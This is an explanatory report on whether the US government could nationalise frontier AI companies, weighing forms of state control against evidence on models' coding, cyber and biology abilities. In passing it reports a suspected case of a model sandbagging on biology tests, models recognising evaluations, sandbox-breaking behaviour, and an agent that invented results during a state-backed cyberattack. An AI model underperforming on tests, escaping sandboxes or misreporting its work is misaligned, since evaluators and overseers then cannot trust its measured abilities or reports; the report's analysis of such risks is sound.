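# Could AI companies be nationalised if their models match top biologists and programmers?

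## What nationalising an AI company means, and where the two scenarios come from

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, with or without the company's consent. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, oil fields and banks. Since 2024, analysts, officials and some heads of AI companies have discussed whether the United States might nationalise the firms that build the most capable AI systems. The usual reason given is national security. Such systems might help an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and might give the country that holds them a military lead.

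The discussion is needlessly confusing because people use "nationalisation" for anything from a licensing rule to a new Manhattan Project. They also conflate three questions: whether a takeover is lawful and practicable, whether it is likely, and whether it would be wise. Someone can consistently believe that the US government could take over an AI company, that it probably will not, and that doing so would be a mistake.

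### What a frontier developer owns

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI come up most in the American debate.

An AI company's central asset is a set of files containing its model's weights. These are the huge quantity of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models. The company also has research staff, unpublished methods, customers, and contracts for cloud capacity, chips and electricity.

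Developers improve their models largely by scaling, which means training and running them with more compute and data. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, described the origins of this approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He and his colleagues first measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they forecast that it would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. He said this forecast first made them expect serious consequences for national security.

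### Ownership, control and the forms between them

The owner of a company can sell it, take its profits and appoint the people who run it. Control is the power to make a particular decision, and someone other than the owner often has it. For example, shareholders own all of a drug company, but the company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. If a government's shares carry no votes, it owns part of the company but has no formal power over its decisions.

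The distinction matters more than usual for AI because most of what a security official might want from a developer is control over a few decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides this control into custody of the models, authority over their release, rules of access, and the final say over how they are used. On this account, formal seizure is only the extreme end of a continuum.

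To compare the forms of state involvement, suppose a company has just finished a model that finds unknown security flaws in software far better than earlier models did, and someone must decide who may use it. Anthropic faced a similar decision with its Mythos model, which it withheld from the general public and gave only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software. With no state involvement, the company decides. The table lists the forms from lightest to heaviest.

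| Form | What the state does | Who decides who may use the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets general rules for developers, such as duties to test models, report results or protect the weights | The company, within the rules |
| Release control | Holds power over whether a model is released and who may use it | The company proposes; a government office can refuse, delay or narrow the release |
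| Compelled supply | Orders the company to serve the government, or to serve it first | The government for its own use, the company for everyone else |
| Equity stake | Holds shares, with or without votes | The company's management, unless the state's votes or a special veto share extend to the decision |
| Seizure | Takes temporary possession and operates the company, which keeps its private owners | A manager who answers to the government, until the company goes back |
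| Nationalisation | Becomes the owner | Managers who answer to the state as owner |
| Centralised project | Leads a single programme that absorbs or replaces private frontier development | The head of the programme, under the government's chain of command |

Compelled supply can leave a model's public release unchanged, since the company loses only its right to refuse one customer. That right was at stake in early 2026, when the defence secretary reportedly threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance industrial production for national defence. Warren and Kim objected to the reported threat in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*.

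The larger a government's equity stake in a company, the closer it comes to nationalisation. Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026) notes that in the 1980s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, took 80 per cent of Continental Illinois, a failing bank, and that the Treasury's rescue programme acquired shares in many banks and other companies after the 2008 crash. Officials presented each purchase as an emergency measure that they would give up as soon as practicable. But an 80 per cent stake is majority ownership even if the government intends to sell it later, so it makes more sense to class it with nationalisation than with a minority stake.

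Seizure and nationalisation can look identical at first, when government managers take over and start giving orders. But shareholders still own a seized company and can expect to get it back, whereas nationalisation ends their ownership and leaves them with, at most, a claim to payment.

The order of the table is not strict. A government with no shares but a veto over every release has more say over security-relevant decisions than one with a tenth of the stock and no votes. The heaviest form, a centralised project, need not involve any change of ownership, because a state can run it through contracts with private firms. The middle of the range is usually called soft nationalisation, which means that the state controls important company decisions while ownership stays private. A standing power to decide which models are released, to whom, and on what terms would qualify, but a duty to file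 reports or an ordinary government contract would not.

### The forecasts of 2024

The question took its present shape in the summer of 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the future of AI. In the chapter on the role of the state, *IV. The Project*, he forecasts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by "27/28", a window he later widens slightly to "late 26/27/28". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, to follow shortly after AGI.

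He argues that each generation of models will make a bigger impression than the last, and that scientists, executives and officials will gradually agree that AGI is close, much as physicists came to agree that an atomic bomb was possible. In his scenario, there is a frightening demonstration along the way, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself. The US government then concludes that the technology will be militarily decisive, and it acts late, clumsily and on an enormous scale.

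He relies on two precedents for the abruptness of that last step. In early 2020, the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. The atomic programme took longer to start. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months to receive 6,000 dollars for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

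Aschenbrenner expects this to lead to a centralised project, which he says need not be "literal nationalization", though it might be. He imagines a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI developers and the government, or something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing may sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells civilian jets as it likes. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He concedes that even this would involve private companies more than is usual for weapons of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

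Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. But much of the chapter argues that a government project is the only sane option, so his arguments that a takeover is likely and that it is wise end up supporting each other. The two precedents are also weaker than they look. Covid put people in hospital and the bomb programme was driven by a world war, but whether AI will produce a comparable moment is disputed. He also has a financial interest in the premise, since he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the note on the author that accompanies Aschenbrenner (2024).

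*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure a superintelligence programme, says the idea entered the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays. It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The period in which Aschenbrenner expected such a programme has not ended. As of mid-2026, The Cairo Review judged the United States to be far from formal nationalisation but said soft nationalisation was already under way.

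That second judgement belongs to a competing forecast, which became known as soft nationalisation within months of Aschenbrenner's essays. It distinguishes controlling a developer from owning one. A government worried about cyberattacks, weapons and the reach of its rivals wants a say over those matters, but gains little by also acquiring a business that sells chatbot subscriptions. It can address each worry with a lighter measure, such as placing inspectors on the premises, requiring security clearances for key staff, approving large training runs, limiting who may become a customer, or taking a seat on the board. On this forecast, officials would adopt these measures one after another as their concern grew, and take ownership only if the measures failed. Ownership would also put at risk the competition that gave American companies their lead, and start a legal and political fight with some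 of the richest corporations in the world.

These are good reasons for a moderately worried government. They would matter much less to one convinced that superintelligence is near and will decide the balance of power, because the lawsuits and compensation would seem minor by comparison. Those who expect soft nationalisation can answer that officials would take years to become that convinced, would try lighter measures along the way, and would stop if those worked. That is plausible if AI advances slowly enough. So the two forecasts differ partly over law and politics, but a large part of the difference is over how capable the models will become, and how fast.

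Amodei's answer depended on the same point. In August 2024 he spoke to Noah Smith, an economist, and Erik Torenberg on their podcast Econ 102, in the episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*. About 15 minutes in, they discussed national security and then Aschenbrenner's essay. According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, which does not always distinguish between the speakers, if scaling continued to hold, models would become assets that a government would want to protect from its adversaries, for instance because they could combine intelligence data or coordinate military logistics. The government might not literally nationalise AI companies, but it would get involved in some way. Amodei found Aschenbrenner's essay interesting and thought it leaned further towards nationalisation than he did.

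His position is therefore conditional, and his company would be among the first candidates for nationalisation. He has reason to play down a takeover, but also to play up the power of what he sells. Smith and Torenberg discussed government control again in Econ 102's *What AI Means for Anthropic, Washington, and Jobs* (2026), after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had put it in the news.

### The two scenarios

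Amodei's condition can turn out either way, and each outcome gives a scenario in which to ask about nationalisation.

In the expert-level scenario, scaling continues and models rival the best human biologists and programmers. They would have to do so in the work itself, such as planning and interpreting experiments or building and breaking large software systems, not just in exams. The summary of the 2024 conversation describes larger models climbing from the level of a college freshman to that of a Nobel laureate. This scenario matters for ownership because weights can be copied. A company with one such model can run as many copies as its data centres can support, and anyone who steals the weights and has enough compute can do the same.

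In the ordinary-technology scenario, AI matters greatly, like electricity or the internet, but it spreads slowly and gives no holder an overwhelming advantage. This is close to the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", and it does not require AI to disappoint. Electricity transformed manufacturing, but factories gained little from it until they found new ways of working, a comparison that also came up on the podcast. Scaling is an observed regularity that no law of nature guarantees, and it might stall for lack of data or because a new, more expensive model turned out hardly better than the last. Aschenbrenner himself allows that regulation may be the appropriate answer if AI develops more slowly.

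Amodei has since spoken as though the condition were nearly met. According to the page for his early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thinks "a country of geniuses in a data center" is a few years away. In an essay later that year, he called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", using the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview as his leading example.

Reality may well fall between the two scenarios, because each combines conditions that can occur separately. Models could equal the best programmers while half a dozen companies in several countries have models about as good, in which case taking over one company would secure no lasting lead. Models might also reach expert level in programming long before biology, because a computer can check a piece of code in seconds, while testing a claim about a living cell takes a laboratory and some weeks. Officials also act on what they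 believe at the time, so a frightened government could take over a company whose technology later proves ordinary, or a complacent one could leave an expert-level model in private hands.

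## How close frontier models are to the best biologists and programmers

The expert-level scenario assumes models that rival the best biologists and programmers, but "expert-level" can refer to four abilities. A model may answer questions that normally only a specialist can answer, complete a task that would take an expert days, produce a result that experts accept as new, or enable someone without training to do an expert's work.

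A model can match experts in several ways, and a government has a different reason to care about each. A model that answers questions correctly changes little until somebody acts on the answers. One that completes work that would take an expert days supplies skilled labour, limited mainly by compute. One that produces new results may give whoever holds them something no rival has. One that lets novices do expert work is a concern regardless of who owns it, because more people could then break into a network or make a weapon.

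By late 2026, models had advanced further in programming than in biology, and in both fields they did best on tasks where someone could check the result quickly.

### Long programming tasks

Models outperformed the best humans on exam-like programming problems in 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, where the best university team solved 11. But contest problems are fully stated and automatically checked, and contestants have only five hours, while professional programmers can spend days on a system that nobody fully understands.

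For longer work, the usual measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for its GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures are how long the tasks take people, and the model may take much less time.

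The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to estimate the upper limit precisely. In May 2026 METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview's figure only as "at least 16 hours".

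In November 2026, METR published new results from a suite with tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

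People disagree about how much METR's graph tells us about ordinary work. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks were also unrealistic, because a computer scored every one, none involved working with or against anyone else, and few had a penalty for mistakes. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph tells us almost nothing about whether models will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a rise from minutes to many hours on tasks of one kind is a real change in ability. But he is right that we can't apply the graph's hours directly to office work.

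Figures from inside the AI companies are much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's chart puts this at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. For the real work that staff hand to AI, Naam derives about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would not explain all of it, because 4 hours is 15 times the OpenAI figure and about 27 times the Google one.

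OpenAI's own figures also show fast improvement. Its agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, their completion rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which reports these figures, also shows that the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, so the trend may partly reflect different work as well as better models.

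How often an agent needs to succeed depends on its use. A manager who has to check every result will find an agent that fails half the time tiresome, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed may be satisfied with one success in ten.

The newest Claude model may do better still on long research tasks. Anthropic told METR that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each worth about a month of unpublished academic work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing the model's system card, which is the developer's report on its tests. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that more than a thousand agents built an operating system in eight days. Those agents ran on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

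### Finding and exploiting security flaws

Computer security suits models well because there is a clear test of whether an exploit (a way of using a flaw to get into a system) works.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so this is evidence about weakly defended systems only.

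In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme for grading dangerous abilities. A month earlier, it could not rule this out. A model counts as Critical if it can independently discover unknown flaws in secure systems, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* for the launch that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems", given the right tools and access.

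The evidence for the rating came mostly from OpenAI's own tests, which were run with the usual safeguards off. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, against 78.5 per cent for OpenAI's previous flagship. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* also describes tests led by human experts, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser with extra protections and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox.

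GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, it got its own code to run in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model broke into a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

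Anthropic's rating of its own model sounds milder. It says Mythos 5.2 has not reached its Tier 2 for cyber, which would require the model to run operations entirely by itself, invent new offensive techniques and adapt to stay inside a network. But the model is extremely good at finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. The model may have read about some of those in training, so the experience of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more persuasive. One of its engineers said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, but its engineers can tell whether a bug is real.

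OpenAI and Anthropic may largely agree about what their models can do, even though only one says its models have crossed a threshold. Each company wrote its own thresholds and applies them to its own products. Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind about Tier 2, and the same question applies to any threshold not tied to a number.

There is less evidence on what novices can do with these abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic said that some of its engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But this is an anecdote, and those engineers work at an AI company and know how to direct a model. A controlled comparison of untrained people with and without the model would be much more informative.

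### Research results that experts accept as new

A browser's maintainers can confirm a newly discovered flaw, but most research has no such check. Someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the answer settles it. Kirgis and colleagues tested models on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have come out since.

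In its November update, METR found a similar weakness in more recent models. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary users complain of something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

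Models have struggled to improve on good human work, even with a clear score to aim at. METR had six models try to shorten the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and METR estimates that people spend around $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the project's maintainer thought most of the ideas were usable in principle but many were unoriginal. These results may already be out of date, because Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a huge jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's score on OpenAI's own version of the task.

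People still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. Researchers in post-training and safety credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

Models can still speed up research a great deal without having the ideas. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because staff used AI. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Humans remained in control and used the models chiefly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that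 outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index behind the estimate also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

In late November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it would refute the claim that models only rearrange what people already know. It would not show that models can do the same in biology, where researchers have no equivalent of Lean for checking results.

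### Biology at the desk and in the laboratory

By 2025, models had overtaken biologists on specialist questions, at least in virology. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. Anthropic now includes this test in its assessment of biological risk, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.

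Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 on longer tasks, in an exercise with a 16-hour limit. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 two months earlier. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

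Real experiments pose difficulties that written exercises don't. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new high for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Vals Science Index, which has models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a system behaves. But that system is simulated, so experiments take seconds and never fail because of a contaminated dish.

The best-known claim of a new biological result from an AI model is in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The enzymes may well still be new to science, but it is unclear how much of the discovery came from the model. Settling that would require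 a record of what the researchers gave it.

The best experiment tested whether models help novices, though it is now old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, or roughly four people against five.

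With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain those differences. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about whether they gave a smaller benefit, and even less about current models. By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

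The developers' ratings are precautionary and rest partly on tests of knowledge. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave a model its High rating in biology in July 2025, on the grounds that it could "meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe harm. Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it helps expert groups to make new and far more destructive ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The CB-1 rating and the trial's result could both be right, since the trial used models more than a year older and nobody has repeated it with Opus 5.5.

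Outside testers disagree about GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Sequitur Research found large improvements in its biological abilities, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought it weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI did report more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, and Anthropic observed the same of Mythos 5.2. If he is right, a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

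### The four tests in coding and biology

In the table, "met" means that models match or beat specialists on a fair measurement. "Partly met" means that they do so only on some tasks, or only according to the developer.

| Test | Coding and cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answers expert questions | **Met.** All 12 problems of a world programming final, September 2025 (OpenAI's own report) | **Met in virology.** Twice the average score of specialists, 2025 (Götting and colleagues) |
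| Completes tasks that take an expert days | **Partly met.** About a working week on METR's tasks, with success half the time, November 2026 (Faisal, relaying The Information). Inside OpenAI, 35 per cent of tasks of 4 to 8 hours, autumn 2026 (OpenAI's own figure) | **Partly met, at the desk only.** Work worth 15 working days within a 16-hour exercise, but of low feasibility, November 2026 (Anthropic's own figure) |
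| Produces results that experts accept as new | **Partly met.** Unknown software flaws, September to November 2026 (OpenAI's own tests; Irregular; Mozilla). Authors rejected answers to two research questions, July 2026 (Kirgis and colleagues) | **Not shown.** Enzyme discovery in dispute, September 2026 (Anthropic's own claim) |
| Enables a non-expert to do expert work | **Partly met.** A working exploit overnight for engineers without security training, April 2026 (Anthropic's own account) | **Not shown in the laboratory.** No measurable benefit in a randomised trial, summer 2025. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 at CB-1, September 2026 (its own assessment) |

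## The national-security reasons for a takeover, and whether each requires one

A government that expects models to reach expert level might want to take over their developers for six reasons. A foreign state might steal the weights. Users might turn the models into weapons. The government might want a decisive military lead over China. A developer might refuse military work, become powerful enough to rival the state, or lose control of its systems.

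All six would be real problems in the expert-level scenario, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. But each justifies government ownership only if no lighter measure would solve it.

### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the compute, data and research that went into training it. The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which notes that to run the model, a thief would need only compute and some knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves might reveal. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer could never be sure of recovering every copy.

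RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from password theft to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, and hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- **SL3:** crime syndicates, terrorist groups and the company's own disgruntled employees.
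- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

At SL5, a company would keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. It would supervise everyone with access, buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, and maintain eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community. A company probably would need that help, because published information doesn't cover everything it must defend against. National-security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intelligence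 agencies know more about such attacks, and have long experience of guarding top-secret material.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If no system can, nationalisation won't help either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A new owner would also struggle to protect the research ideas behind a model. RAND explains in a later report that these are harder to guard than weights because they leak through code, documents and conversation. A takeover that drove researchers abroad could spread them.

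The government can help secure an AI company without owning it. Private firms run nuclear plants and contractors hold classified information, both under security rules that the government enforces. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and proposes several schemes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would impose security standards on developers of high-risk models. Officials would inspect the companies, try to break into their systems, and fine or suspend those that fell short. This scheme offers the best protection against foreign states of those proposed, but it costs the industry the most.

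Voluntary security measures are unlikely to be enough against the most capable states. Companies have strong reasons to protect their model weights, their most valuable asset, but a company whose weights are stolen bears only part of the damage. A company that pays for slow, expensive security may also fall behind a rival that does not.

Time is a more serious problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls intended to protect AI systems from such states by 2028 or 2029, and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff that take years to arrange. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's timetable might feel it couldn't wait, but taking ownership would not get a secure data centre built any sooner.

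Government ownership might be necessary if the only way to protect a model were to withdraw it from all customers, because the company would then have no commercial reason to keep it. Even then, the government could first offer to pay the company to run the model in isolation.

### Weapons in the hands of users

Large-scale destruction requires motive and ability, and few people have both. Amodei has argued that AI could change this by giving everyone the help of a genius. Noah Smith quotes him in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, March 2026) but thinks he understates the danger. Amodei imagined a chatbot that teaches a terrorist what to do, whereas Smith expects AI agents to carry out much of an attack themselves.

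The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's work because it exaggerated or invented results. Still, such attacks are becoming cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, though no public model had completed the attack by then.

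The case is weaker for biology, since nobody has shown that current models enable novices to do the laboratory work. A Noahpinion reader objected to Smith that even a model with perfect instructions can't make a virus without a laboratory, and that governments regulate the physical process of making weapons, not information about it. That is a good reason to watch laboratories and their suppliers, but the objection is less reassuring if an AI agent can find a laboratory willing to do the work, as Smith fears.

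None of this depends much on who owns the developer. A state-owned company that sold the same model to the same customers would create the same danger. The danger depends on who can use the model and for what, so the natural remedy is to control its release, including by limiting dangerous functions and checking customers. Smith himself compares AI agents with cars, which people are allowed to own even though a driver can kill a crowd, because banning cars would devastate the economy.

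Release controls can be clumsy. In June 2026 the United States required export licences for two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Release controls also can't reach models published in other countries. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the model's weights. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

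Nationalising every American developer would not give the US government control of Kimi K3. Misuse would justify government ownership only if companies kept evading release limits despite penalties, and if models outside the government's reach were far less dangerous than the ones it took over.

### A decisive lead over China

The case for a centralised project rests mostly on competition with China. Expert-level models could help a military find flaws in enemy networks, analyse intelligence and design weapons. They could also speed up AI research, so the first country to have them might pull further ahead each month. On this view, a government should not leave such an advantage divided among competing companies.

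But a technical lead gives a military advantage only if the armed forces can use it in time. If American models are six months ahead, the armed forces have six months to turn them into working capabilities, and the result must be strong enough that China can't simply catch up afterwards. This is most plausible in cyber operations, which need no new factories, whereas a better missile design would still have to be tested and produced. The Cairo Review relays reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos in June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which did not require the agency to own Anthropic.

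China would also respond. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, agrees that the United States should stop authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world. But she warns that the United States would have to use a decisive advantage without violence, leave its rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation, which may be impossible. Ben Thompson sees a similar risk in cutting China off from advanced chips. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons and China can't have it, China's best move may be to destroy TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, so that nobody can have it.

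The Cairo Review makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which argues that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive lead. Together, these positions may lead China to see safety rules as a way of holding it back, and both governments may seek closer ties with their AI developers. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested using the American lead to build an international system for safer AI, possibly including China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Nationalisation would probably make such an agreement harder to reach, since China would be negotiating about a weapons programme rather than a civilian industry.

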